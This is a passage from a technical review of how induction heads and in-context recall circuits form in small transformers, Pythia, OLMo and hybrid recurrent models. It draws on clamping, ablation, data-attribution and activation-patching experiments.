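They illustrate this idea with three vectors that have to combine into a target. A simpler version uses three numbers whose product has to reach 1. With the loss $\frac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$, the first number changes at the rate

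$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1 - abc)$$

If all three numbers start near zero, $bc$ is tiny, so $a$ barely changes at first. If $b$ and $c$ are clamped at 1, the equation becomes $da/dt = 1-a$, and $a$ rises smoothly toward 1 from the start. The times below are not from the paper, and they assume that every unclamped number starts at 0.01.

| Numbers left to learn | Time for the product to reach 0.1 | Further time to reach 0.9 |
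|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Two | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Three | 98 | 2.0 |

When there are more parts to learn, the plateau is much longer, but the rise at the end takes about the same time. A sudden drop in the loss after clamping is therefore a sign that at least two interacting parts are still to be learned.

Researchers can also clamp a part by freezing its trained weights, but the result can depend on where those weights came from. When Singh and colleagues froze the first layer, the second layer learned much faster if the frozen weights came from a run with the same random starting weights than if they came from another run. The frozen layers all copied the preceding token, but they could write it into different directions of the residual stream, and the second layer had to learn which direction to read. Clamping activations avoids much of this problem, but it still applies to the moving-window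 experiments because they use frozen weights.

The paper groups the five computations in its account of the induction circuit into three subcircuits: key copying, selection and output copying. Only routing is split between subcircuits. Selection includes reading the query and key vectors from the right parts of the residual stream, and output copying includes reading the value vector. The subcircuits correspond roughly to the three numbers $b_1$, $b_2$ and $c$ in Reddy's model, but the paper derived them from interventions on a transformer during training.

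In the clamping experiments, Head 3 was the only active head in the second layer. To clamp the selection step, the researchers gave the correct label an attention weight of 1. To clamp output copying, they used the head's attention scores for the two labels as those labels' output scores and ruled out all other labels.

Clamping the key-copying step took two passes through the network. For the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", the second layer first computed its attention from "A A 0 B A", which replaces each middle token with the one before it. It then applied that attention to the original sequence. This makes the task slightly easier than normal, because the copied tokens and the original ones never share a vector.

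| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 sequences |
| Attention to the preceding token | The other four computations | Similar plateau and drop |
| Key copying | Selection and output copying | Sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 sequences |
| Key copying and selection | Output copying | Smooth fall |
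| Output copying | Key copying and selection | Small plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 sequences |
| Key copying and output copying | Selection | Nearly smooth fall |

(The paper gives these durations in "iterations", but they must be sequences. A full run used a million sequences in batches of 32, which is only about 31,000 updates.)

In the second row, a first-layer head attended perfectly to the preceding token from the first training step, yet the network still went through a plateau and a sudden drop. This matters for interpreting attention traces, because value-to-key attention can be ideal long before the network can recall anything. Forcing all eight first-layer heads to attend to the preceding token made learning much slower, probably because some of them normally help with output copying.

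Clamping the complete attention pattern of Head 3 removed the jump. The network then only had to learn output copying, which it did smoothly. When the researchers clamped output copying instead, a small plateau and sudden drop remained, which showed that key copying and selection also delay each other's learning.

None of these clamps leaves key copying as the only thing to learn, so the evidence that key copying is a single, smoothly learned part is less direct than the evidence for the other two parts.

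Singh and colleagues also compared clamping with a more common method, in which researchers alter checkpoints from a normal training run. When they gave the induction head perfect attention at each checkpoint, the loss still dropped suddenly between earlier and later checkpoints. In a normal run, output copying develops alongside the other parts of the circuit, so it also improves suddenly. When they instead trained the network with perfect attention from the start, it learned output copying smoothly. Altering checkpoints can therefore show what a network is able to do at each point in training without showing what held it back.

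### How output copying affects the timing

Increasing the number of either characters or labels delayed the jump. To find out why, Singh and colleagues repeated these changes with two of the three subcircuits clamped. More characters slowed selection but not output copying, while more labels did the reverse.

This separation is partly built into the method. Fixing a head's attention on the correct label, for example, removes the need to distinguish between characters. But it doesn't determine how much longer the network takes to learn to copy when there are more labels, and the experiment shows that this delay can be large. In the full network, selection and output copying develop together, so adding labels also makes attention concentrate later. An attention trace would show that delay without identifying output copying as the cause.

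Reddy's model would predict the opposite effect at the start of training. With two pairs, its initial slope for $c$ rises from 0.12 to 0.17 when the number of labels increases from 5 to 15, so output copying should develop sooner. The results probably differ because the model uses a single number for copying every label, whereas a transformer's matrices have to learn to tell the labels apart.

Heads can also differ in how well they copy what they attend to. After training, Singh and colleagues gave each second-layer head perfect attention and tested it alone. Head 3's errors fell from 1,553 to 58 out of 78,400 sequences, so almost all its mistakes had come from attention. Head 7 was right only 71% of the time even with perfect attention. The two heads would look equally good on an attention plot in this test, because both put all their weight on the correct label.

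Some of the copying also depends on the trained network's five first-layer heads that don't attend to the preceding token. Removing them while keeping the second layer's attention unchanged reduced accuracy to 34%, because the second layer moves information that these heads help prepare. Removing the three previous-token heads in the same way left accuracy at 99.85%, because they mainly affect where the second layer attends, which the experiment kept fixed.

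A network can even make use of a head that attends to the wrong token. In another experiment, researchers made one second-layer head attend only to the incorrect label throughout training and left the other heads free to learn. The loss still fell smoothly. The network copied both labels from the sequence and used this head to subtract the incorrect one, so the head helped produce the right answer even though its induction strength was −1, the lowest possible value.

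Both studies support the view that attention limits how quickly the network can learn the task. With the right attention pattern in place from the start, the moving-window network had almost no plateau, and the character network learned smoothly. Their results seem to conflict on the parts of the network that use the information attention delivers. A trained feed-forward part didn't help on the moving-window sum, while ideal output copying shortened the transition on the character task. The methods may explain the difference, because the copying clamp works with whatever vectors the new network produces, while a frozen feed-forward part works only with vectors like those from the network it was trained in. A clamp that performed modular addition directly would be a fairer test.

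A later study also suggests that trained weights are not always a useful head start. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a similar two-layer network on sequences with 12,800 kinds of characters. When the labels changed from sequence to sequence, the network got stuck on a long plateau. It learned quickly when it received a second layer and output weights from a network trained on fixed labels. In a stricter test, these weights came from a network that had never been able to use the pairings in the sequence. The new network then learned the task only if the weights came from checkpoints between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences.

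In their main experiment, each character kept the same label throughout training, and the sequence also contained the matching character-label pair. The network first used that pair to find the answer. Later, it relied on the label it had learned for the character, but only if that label appeared in the sequence. In both cases, the second-layer heads attended to the correct label and copied it, and this layer changed little after forming. The first-layer heads switched from attending to the preceding token to attending to the current token. Both methods pick the same label on the training sequences, so query-to-value attention alone can't show whether the network found the label using the pair in the sequence or an association stored in its weights.

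## Do language models show the same changes during pretraining?

Researchers trained the small networks many times in their experiments. Few groups can afford to do that with a large model, so most evidence about language models comes from testing saved checkpoints on sequences that contain a repeated passage.

### A bump in the loss

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformer language models during training. The smallest had one layer, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They defined in-context learning as how much better a model predicts tokens late in a passage than early ones, and measured it as the loss on token 500 minus the loss on token 50.

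In models with more than one layer, most of this ability appeared in a short period, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Before that, the gap between the loss at token 50 and the lower loss at token 500 was less than 0.15. Afterwards it was about 0.4, so the model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The gap then stayed the same for the rest of training and was similar in models of all sizes.

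In the same period, which they called a phase change, induction heads formed abruptly. The loss curve, which otherwise flattened steadily, had a visible bump. The models' predictions on a fixed set of 10,000 tokens also began to change in a new direction. The one-layer model showed none of these changes.

Individual predictions changed as if the models had begun to copy earlier text. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, they got better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

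To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues made them easier to form. They gave each head a trainable number $\alpha$ that mixes the key vector at each position with the one before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma$ maps $\alpha$ to a value between 0 and 1. The mixture gives a position's key vector information about the preceding token, which a previous-token head would normally have to supply. With this change, a one-layer model also went through the phase change, and a two-layer model went through it earlier. The change was still abrupt, as it was when Singh and colleagues clamped the key-copying step.

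They also removed heads from trained models. In small models with only attention layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared with the induction heads. In small models with feed-forward layers, removal did damage as well, but some in-context learning there may come from attention and feed-forward layers working together, which makes the effect harder to interpret. For the large models, they had no ablations. Their own rating of the evidence reflects this:

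| Claim about in-context learning | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some of it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The correlation in large models is also coarse, because Olsson and colleagues had about 15 snapshots of each model, at step numbers that doubled each time. For models with up to 16 layers, consecutive snapshots fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one is inside the period of change. A shared cause could also explain the correlation. The models may have learned at this point how one layer can use another's output, which would allow induction heads and many other mechanisms to form at once.

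The small models have 200 snapshots each, so the timing of their phase change is much clearer. It came between 1 and 3 billion tokens, but the learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion, so the training schedule could be a cause. Olsson and colleagues don't think scheduled changes in training explain the phase change. The models with mixed keys support this view, because they went through the transition earlier on the same schedule.

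Aoyama and colleagues used closely spaced checkpoints to compare attention with behaviour in a 125-million-parameter model trained on web text. The best head's attention to the right token and its direct contribution to that token's score jumped at about the same time. The model's accuracy on repeated random sequences rose slightly later, partly because a prediction counts as accurate only when the right token ranks first. The token can climb from last among 50,257 candidates to second without changing accuracy, and its average rank did improve along with attention.

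### Training text that produces induction heads

Changing the architecture is one way to move the transition. Changing the training text is another, and Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, found out which pieces of text to change. They retrained the four smallest Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, and saved checkpoints often while induction heads were forming. For each training sequence $z$ in that period, they estimated its influence on a chosen head:

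$$I(z) = -\nabla L(z)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla f$$

$L(z)$ is the loss on the sequence $z$, and $f$ measures how strongly the head raises the score of the correct next token on repeated random sequences. Both gradients are with respect to the head's parameters only, and $H^{-1}$ corrects for the curvature of the loss. A sequence has high influence if the update that lowers its loss also makes the head better at induction.

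About 10% of the sequences accounted for up to half of the total influence. The most influential sequences were full of repetition and included XML files, LaTeX, program code, database entries and strings such as "AczgAczgAczg".

An influence score is only an estimate, so Chen and colleagues tested it by retraining. When they blocked learning from the most influential sequences, at most about 10% of the data, the induction head formed later or more weakly. When they duplicated those sequences, it formed sooner. Blocking or duplicating the same number of random sequences had almost no effect. The models eventually reached similar induction scores either way, so the influential sequences mainly change how fast the head develops.

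The influential sequences were spread evenly through training, and sequences from earlier or later stages worked when swapped into the period of rapid change. Induction scores kept rising even when the researchers blocked 95% of the sequences in that period. So a sudden rise in attention doesn't require a sudden change in the data, as the simplified models of attention also predict.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the attention score reflects what the head does. They gave the 14-million-parameter model sequences in which a random pattern A B C appeared once, followed after a gap by A B, and measured how much the score of C fell when they removed the head:

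$$\Delta_h = \text{score}(C) - \text{score}(C \text{ without head } h)$$

$\Delta_h$ rose during the same period of training as the attention score, and the two measures ranked the normal, blocked and duplicated runs in the same order. The attention trace was therefore a good guide to this head's effect on the output. The researchers checked only one head in one small model, and they had selected that head for its high induction score.

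In another test, the researchers replaced $f$ with the head's attention to the correct token, ignoring what the head wrote into the output. Duplicating the sequences that ranked highest on this measure helped the induction head less than duplicating the original selection. Other text with the same repeated word pairs and triples and similar general properties also worked less well than the original selection.

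In-context learning improved when Chen and colleagues sped up the formation of induction heads and weakened when they slowed it. They call this causal evidence of a link, while allowing for hidden common causes. However, their intervention changes the training text, and repetitive text could also teach other heads to use context. Removing the induction heads, as Olsson and colleagues did in small models, is a more direct test.

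The useful patterns carried over between model sizes. Chen and colleagues had a language model extract about 900 patterns from the 14-million-parameter model's most influential text. The language model then wrote programs to generate more text with these patterns. Adding this artificial text raised induction scores by 10% to 16% in all four models. In the largest model, the score rose from 0.508 to 0.558, whereas patterns from that model's own influential text raised it only to 0.521.

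Models whose induction heads form earlier do not always reach a lower final loss. Larger batches make induction heads form earlier, and in Aoyama and colleagues' runs with a context of 1,024 tokens, they also lowered the final loss up to a batch size of 64. Beyond 64, larger batches raised the final loss, probably because each run was fixed at one billion tokens and so had too few updates.

### How timing varies between runs

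A single training run can't show how much of the timing is chance. The Pythia models are useful here because their developers also released repeated runs of the smaller sizes. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* covers five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds each. Besides the synthetic tasks described earlier, the researchers used four tests on text:

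| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Copying | Finish the second copy of a string, such as predicting 9 after "1 … 9 1 … 8" |
| In-context repetition | Predict "tion" after "atten-" when the whole word has appeared before |
| Pattern completion | Continue a numbered list |
| Indirect object identification | Name the person who receives something in a sentence about Mary and John |

Each test used a single example. The researchers looked for the first checkpoint where the correct token was the model's most likely prediction, and they counted the ability as present at that point.

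On the copying test, models of the same size that differed only in their random seed succeeded at very different points in training, and some of the smaller models never succeeded. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs at each size succeeded. Larger models succeeded earlier on average. The probability of the correct token stayed low for a long time and then rose steeply from one checkpoint to the next.

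After step 512, the next public checkpoint is at step 1,000, and later ones are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens. That gap is nearly as long as the whole phase change in Olsson and colleagues' models. Chen and colleagues sampled their run more closely and found that the 14-million-parameter model's induction score climbed from step 1,200 to step 2,000. A rise of that length could fit entirely between two public checkpoints. "Abrupt" here therefore means within 0.7% of the training run, and the model may have improved gradually during that time.

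Aoyama and colleagues found that model size didn't influence when induction heads emerge, but they dated emergence by the start of the rise in attention. By their rule, this rise should start after about 390 updates at any size for Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. In Chen and colleagues' runs, the periods over which induction heads formed ended at about step 2,000 for the smallest model, then 1,200, 1,000 and 800 for the larger ones. These results seem to conflict, but heads in models of different sizes could start to form together and finish at different times, though this is only one run per size.

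Passing the copying test also takes more than a first induction head. In an additional experiment, the researchers trained models with 160 million parameters on a different text collection, and none passed the test within 5,000 steps, although Chen and colleagues' model of that size had an induction head by step 800. Training briefly on artificial sequences first tended to make in-context repetition appear earlier, even counting the extra tokens, but it did not consistently help with numbered lists. The researchers treat these results as preliminary because they used only four seeds.

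### Moving attention back one checkpoint

To test whether attention accounted for the jumps, the researchers compared the first checkpoint that passed a test with the one just before it. They ran the later checkpoint on the test text and recorded one head's attention weights, $S'$. They then ran the earlier checkpoint on the same text, replacing that head's own weights, $S$, with $S'$. This changed the head's output from $SV$ to $S'V$, where $V$ is the earlier checkpoint's value vectors. They changed nothing else in the earlier checkpoint.

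First they replaced the attention of each head separately and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct token. They left out heads that seemed to be turning into attention sinks, meaning heads whose attention to the first token had grown at every position. Then they replaced the attention of the top 16 heads together.

This was enough to make the earlier checkpoint produce the correct answer. The researchers say it recovered most of the performance, though they show this in plots without a table of values. Replacing more heads recovered more, so the improvement didn't depend on one head. On the copying test, one of the selected heads had changed from nearly uniform attention to attending to the preceding token, and another had developed a copying pattern. In the sentence about Mary and John, a head that had attended mainly to the wrong name, John, had switched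 to Mary.

The size of the effect is hard to judge because the researchers chose the 16 heads for raising a probability and then reported that same probability. A stricter test would choose heads on one example and replace them on another, or compare the chosen heads with 16 random ones. Sixteen heads is also a large share of a small model, and would be two thirds of the 24 heads in the 14-million-parameter Pythia.

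In a separate comparison, the researchers selected 16 heads in the 410-million-parameter models for each of several copying examples, and the sets overlapped more than random choices would. On average, two sets shared about 6 heads. These made up 0.23 of all the heads in either set, compared with 0.05 for random choices. The share ranged from 0.46 in one run to 0.07 in another, where only two heads were shared. The comparison includes only seven of the ten runs because the other three failed on at least one example, so whether a model counts as able to copy depends partly on the example used to test it.

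The experiment shows that the earlier checkpoint could already use the right information if attention delivered it, but not that attention was the only thing that had changed. The weights of a later-layer head depend on the layers below it. If an early head had become better at copying key identities forward, the selection head's attention would have become sharper, and the transferred weights would include that benefit. The altered checkpoints of Singh and colleagues' small network had a similar limit.

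### Induction heads and sinks in billion-parameter models

Xu followed three larger models over much longer training runs. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only 8 of 64 feed-forward networks, so about one billion of its seven billion parameters are active at a time. OLMo 1B and OLMoE were trained on DCLM, a large collection of web text, and Pythia on an older collection called the Pile.

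Each test sequence had 256 random tokens, including a pair A B and a second A at the end. Xu counted a head as an induction head if its selectivity for the B was at least 50.

| Tokens of training (billions) | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 300 | 3,048 | 5,117 |
| Two thirds of the final induction heads detectable | 6 (2%) | 10 (0.3%) | 41 (0.8%) |
| All of the final induction heads detectable | 80 | 3,048 | 1,677 |
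| At least three induction heads, final or not | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| Half of all heads are attention sinks | 300 | 264 | 419 |

So most of the final induction heads are present very early. But the final sets are small, with three heads each in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B and four in OLMoE. "Two thirds" therefore means two of three heads in the first two models and can only be approximate for OLMoE.

Xu concludes that induction heads and attention sinks form in separate events in the two DCLM models, with sinks forming after 10 to 20 times as many training tokens. In OLMo 1B, induction heads form at 23 billion tokens and sinks at 264 billion. In OLMoE, the figures are 20 billion and 419 billion, but its earliest public checkpoint is at 20 billion, so its induction heads could have formed long before that.

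However, the gap depends on the chosen milestones. The milestone for induction heads is three heads, about 1% of the heads in these models, while the milestone for sinks is half of all heads. At 20 billion tokens, about nine of OLMoE's 256 heads (3.5%) were already sinks, more than the number of induction heads. The share of sinks passed 10% at 41 billion tokens. The data support the claim that sinks keep spreading long after induction heads appear, but in OLMoE they don't show that induction heads came first.

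Sinks and induction heads develop differently. No head in the first two layers became a sink at any checkpoint of any model. Sinks appeared first in the middle layers and then spread outwards, and once a head became a sink, it remained one.

Xu also looked for changes before attention concentrates, using the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent directions a head's output covers across the 2,000 test sequences. For the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B, this ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion training tokens. At 0.54 billion tokens, the head's selectivity was only 0.2, below the uniform level, and it rose steeply only later. So the head's output had begun to depend on the content of the sequence before the head attended to the right token. A head that attended to its own position would show the same increase in participation ratio, since the token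 there differs between sequences. The ratio also rises for heads with other functions, so it isn't enough on its own to predict which heads will become induction heads.

### Heads that join and leave

The early induction heads are not all the same heads as the final ones. Xu compared the set at the first checkpoint where any head qualified with the set at the end. The overlap is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. It was about a third in every model, but a third can come about in different ways. The following head counts are the ones that fit Xu's overlaps, final sets and reported dropouts:

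| Model | At formation | Dropped out | Joined later | Final | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2/7 = 0.29 |

In OLMo 1B, at least one head must have dropped out of the set after 23 billion tokens, because three heads qualified at that point and one of the final three qualified only at the end. In the other two models, strong heads lost the pattern. OLMoE's two most selective early heads fell from 165 to 3 and from 156 to 1.

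The function sometimes remained after the attention pattern disappeared. Xu set the output of selected heads to zero and measured the change in accuracy on the test sequences, using random heads from the same layers as a control.

| Heads removed | What they had become | Change at formation (points) | Change at the end (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, three dropouts | Attention sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
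| Pythia 1B, final induction heads | Still induction heads | – | −3.8 |
| OLMoE, all dropouts | Mixed | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE, one dropout from layer 10 | Attention sink | – | −0.3 |
| OLMoE, one dropout from layer 6 | Duplicate-token head | – | −3.1 |

The heads that had become sinks no longer mattered for the task. The layer-6 head in OLMoE had become a duplicate-token head, which attends from a token to an earlier copy of the same token. It no longer attended to the B, but removing it still hurt performance considerably. Another head, in layer 3, had been a duplicate-token head at every checkpoint and had never qualified as an induction head. Removing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads.

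These changes are large relative to the models' accuracy. At the end of training, Pythia 1B got about 4% of the test sequences right and OLMoE about 5%, so one head accounted for well over half of OLMoE's remaining accuracy. Both models must have done better when the heads first formed, since removing heads at that point lowered their accuracy by more than 10 points. The effects of single heads add up to more than the total, as we would expect if several heads perform steps in one computation.

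Xu's explanation is that finding the earlier copy of a token is a step of induction. This step is not part of the standard recall circuit, but it is part of the alternative algorithm that does arithmetic on positions. Olsson and colleagues reported signs of this algorithm in GPT-2. Xu did not test whether it is used in OLMoE, the only one of the three models in which an induction head turned into a duplicate-token head.

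Chen and colleagues also saw heads exchange roles. In their 14-million-parameter model, changing the training text raised or lowered the heads' induction scores by at most about 0.1. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head's score fell by 0.26 while other heads became stronger.

Which heads take part also depends on the random seed. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter transformer, much smaller than the three large models, six times on children's stories. Xu occasionally inserted a sentence giving a secret code and later asked for the code. The model learned to answer in all six runs, but used different heads in each. In one run, removing four first-layer heads lowered accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four others from the same layer had no effect. First-layer heads may be enough here because each sequence contains only one code, from a fixed list of 512, so a head can recognise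 it without matching a key to a value.

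## What shows that a head copies or selects information?

Xu also measured where the four first-layer heads in the secret-code model attend. At the position where the model must output the code, each head puts 0.14 to 0.27 of its attention on the code's first appearance. Four comparison heads from the same layer put 0.03 to 0.05 there. All eight put only 0.003 or 0.004 on a typical other position. Xu labels the code "KEY", but in recall terms this is query-to-value attention, because the code is the token the model must output. Xu concludes that these heads find the code and write it into the residual stream.

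Researchers often reason the same way about recall, inferring key copying from high value-to-key attention and selection from high query-to-value attention. Either inference may be right, but the attention weights alone don't confirm it. In the eleven-token example, position 8 could attend to the Z at position 7 without storing a usable record that it was a Z. Even if position 8 stores that record, the second-layer head might not use it, for instance if it finds position 8 by arithmetic on positions. The weight on position 8 also doesn't determine what the head writes into the prediction.

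| What the weights leave untested | Experiment | Result if the step is real |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the key's identity reached the value position | Change the key token, then restore the original vector at the value position | The right answer returns |
| Whether the later head used it to select | Restore only the key vector that the later head computes there | The right answer returns |
| Whether the selected value reached the output | Swap the value tokens while holding attention fixed, and convert the head's output into token scores | The answer follows the value, and the attended token's score rises |

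### Repairing the value position

Suppose we replace the Z at position 7 with a Q. The sequence becomes Y I A X U R Q Y C A Z, so the query has no earlier match and nothing in the sequence determines the answer. We then run the network on this sequence, but replace the first layer's output vector at position 8 with the one from the original sequence. The token at position 8 is Y in both runs, so the two vectors can differ only because of the changed key. If the network outputs Y again, the restored vector must contain the information the second layer was missing.

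In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) ran this test on small two-layer networks with 32 pairs per list. They compared transformers with state space models such as Mamba, which replace attention with a running summary of the sequence. The table gives the average probability of the right answer, in per cent, for networks of width 256. Guessing among the 32 listed values would give about 3%.

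| | Original | Key changed | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |

In the transformer, the first layer had moved the key's identity to the value position, so restoring that position was enough to undo the effect of the change on the second layer. In Mamba, the first layer had already moved the answer to the query position, so only restoring the query position helped.

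Mamba still joins keys to values, but within a single layer. A short convolution mixes each token with the few before it, and the running summary then carries the result forward. When Arora and colleagues removed the convolution or shrank it to a single token, Mamba failed to learn the task.

The repair replaces the whole vector at position 8, from which the second-layer head computes both its key vector and its value vector. So the experiment shows that the key's identity reached position 8 and affected the result, but not that it affected where the head attended.

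### Repairing only the key vector

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) separated these two possibilities in *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*. They worked mainly with hybrid models, which put one or more recurrent or sliding-window attention layers before each full attention layer. Recurrent layers keep a running state, as Mamba does, and sliding-window layers attend only to the last few tokens. Both take less compute than full attention. This layout helps because most of the key copying and most of the selection happen in different layers.

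The researchers trained their smallest models, which had two to four layers, on recall and related tasks. They trained larger models, with 79 million and 318 million parameters, on web text, and also tested Qwen3.5-4B, a released hybrid model.

Each test prompt has the form A B … C D … A, where B is the right answer and D is a distractor. The outcome measure is the margin $m$, the score of B minus the score of D. Recurrent layers have no attention weights to compare with those of other layers, so Cheng and colleagues looked at the update $u$ that each layer adds to the residual stream. They replaced one update with the matching update from an altered prompt, scaled to the same size, and measured how much of the margin disappeared:

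$$\tilde u = u_{\text{altered}}\cdot\frac{\text{RMS}(u_{\text{original}})}{\text{RMS}(u_{\text{altered}})}, \qquad \delta = m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{patched}}$$

RMS is the root mean square of a vector's entries. Without the scaling, a replacement could have a large effect just because it was a longer vector.

| Step | Name in the paper | The altered prompt | What they replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
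| Key copying | Carrying | A different token before B | The update at B's position |
| Selection | Matching | The pairs rearranged as C B … A D | The update at the query position |
| Output copying | Copying | Different value tokens, with keys, query and attention fixed | The value information that the head delivers to the query position |

In the hybrids, changing the token before B had the largest effect in the lower-compute layers that precede a full attention layer. Selection and output copying took place in that attention layer.

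Breaking a step in a working run shows that the model needs that step. Cheng and colleagues also repaired broken runs to find out exactly what was missing. They disrupted key copying around B's position, then restored one vector at a time inside the later attention layer. The first five rows below give changes in the margin. The last two give changes in the loss, where a positive number in the repair columns means that the loss recovered.

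| Model | Damage | Key vector at B restored | Value vector at B restored | Key vector elsewhere restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small recurrent hybrid, two layers | 4.42 | 4.42 | 0.12 | −1.10 |
| Small recurrent hybrid, four layers | 6.49 | 6.37 | 0.17 | −1.25 |
| Recurrent hybrid, 79 million | 2.71 | 2.68 | at most 0.06 | −1.34 |
| Recurrent hybrid, 318 million | 2.22 | 1.84 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.44 | 1.42 | 0.03 | – |
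| Sliding-window hybrid, window of 2 | 1.29 | 1.30 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Sliding-window hybrid, window of 8 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

Restoring the key vector at B therefore reversed between 83% and slightly over 100% of the damage. Restoring the value vector reversed almost none of it, which is a good control because the model computes that vector from the same damaged residual stream. Restoring the query vector had an effect of at most 0.01. This control is weaker because, where the attention layer comes directly after the damaged one, damage at B's position can't have changed the query vector.

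The 83% for the 318-million-parameter model is the sum of two repairs, 1.33 in one attention layer and 0.51 in another, which might overlap. A cleaner test on a single attention layer of that model recovered about 80%. None of the seven rows covers an ordinary transformer, so the evidence for ordinary transformers comes from the coarser repair by Arora and colleagues and earlier findings about induction heads.

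Another of their experiments tested whether selection is a match between query and key. They took a network that could recall a label when the query repeated an earlier adjective exactly, and trained only the vectors of the 16 adjectives until the network could recall the label from any adjective of the same category. For example, the query "pleasant" could then retrieve the label of "wonderful". The original network scored 36% on this task, and the adapted one scored 100%. Moving the adapted query vectors alone into the original network raised its accuracy to 62%, moving the key vectors alone raised it to 51%, and moving both raised it to 100%. Moving the value vectors left it at 36%.

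The same adaptation produced selection errors that the researchers could trace. Accuracy fell to 21% when the prompt contained sixteen adjective–label pairs and fifteen were from the right category but had a conflicting label. Replacing the key vectors of those fifteen distractors with key vectors from another category restored accuracy to 100%. Replacing their value vectors instead left accuracy at 21%.

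The position holding a value may need to store more than the preceding token. In "Anna chose Oslo" and "Ben chose Rome", both cities follow "chose", so the preceding word isn't enough to distinguish them. In a small network built to test this, accuracy was about 50% when the name was outside the first layer's reach and 100% when it was within reach. Cutting the connection that brought in the name returned accuracy to about 50%. Restoring the original key vector then brought it back to 100%, while restoring the value vector didn't help.

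Cutting the connection to the preceding word was just as harmful, leaving accuracy between 46% and 48%. In this case, a trace of attention to the preceding token would show only half of what the value position depends on.

### High recall without key copying

Cheng and colleagues also built a case where a network recalls well and the circuit is missing. The network has one recurrent layer followed by one attention layer. In slightly simplified form, the recurrent layer's output at position $t$ is proportional to

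$$V_t + g\sum_{j<t}\gamma^{\,t-j}\,\beta_j\,(Q_t\cdot K_j)\,V_j$$

The number $\gamma$ sets how slowly old information fades. For a pair 20 tokens back, $\gamma = 0.5$ leaves about a millionth of the signal, while $\gamma = 0.99$ leaves 82%. The number $g$ sets how strongly the layer reads the stored information, and $\beta_j$ sets how much the layer stores at each position. A short convolution mixes each token with its predecessors before the layer computes $K_j$, so $K_j$ can contain the identity of the preceding token. The layer can then match the query to the right pair by itself and send the value directly to the query position.

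They trained five networks at each setting:

| Recurrent memory | Recall | Effect of key copying | Effect of direct readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak ($\gamma = 0.5$, $g = 0.5$) | 93.0% | 7.07 | 0.00 |
| Strong ($\gamma = 0.99$, $g = 3.5$) | 97.7% | 0.00 | 24.67 |

Recall here is how often the right value outscores the distractor, so guessing gives 50%. The networks with strong memory recalled slightly better, but did so without the two-layer circuit. A researcher couldn't tell from the recall scores alone that the mechanism had changed.

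The two routes also compete during training. At an intermediate setting ($\gamma = 0.95$, $g = 2$), only three of five networks learned the two-layer route within the time allowed. Part of the recurrent layer serves both routes. When the researchers stopped the gradients for one route from working against the other in that part, the average key-copying effect rose from 4.1 to 7.9 and recall rose from 80% to 95%.

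Ordinary transformers have no recurrent state, but good recall doesn't identify their circuit either, since they too have other ways to find the answer.

### From the attended token to the answer

Even perfect selection doesn't show that a head copies the selected value to the output. Cheng and colleagues mapped how much attention each head gives the right value, how much it matters for selection, and how much it matters for output copying. In each of the eight cases, which covered different models, training runs and layers, the head that mattered most for selection also mattered most for output copying. That head did not always have the largest attention weight.

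Some heads make the token they attend to less likely to be predicted. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is Mary, and a model can reach it partly by ruling out John. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for heads that attend from the end of such sentences to the repeated name. In OLMo 1B, removing the top five lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points, while removing five random heads from the same layers lowered it by about 7 on average. The model relies on these heads to answer correctly, although an attention plot would suggest that they favor the wrong name.

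Some heads attend to one token and write a different one. Successor heads, which Xu also discusses, attend to an item such as "Tuesday" and raise the score of "Wednesday". This is why Olsson and colleagues' definition of induction heads requires the output to raise the score of the attended token. Researchers can check this directly by multiplying the head's output by the matrix that turns the residual stream into token scores. The check leaves out the head's effects through later layers, so a head that passes information to a later layer for processing could fail it and still matter.

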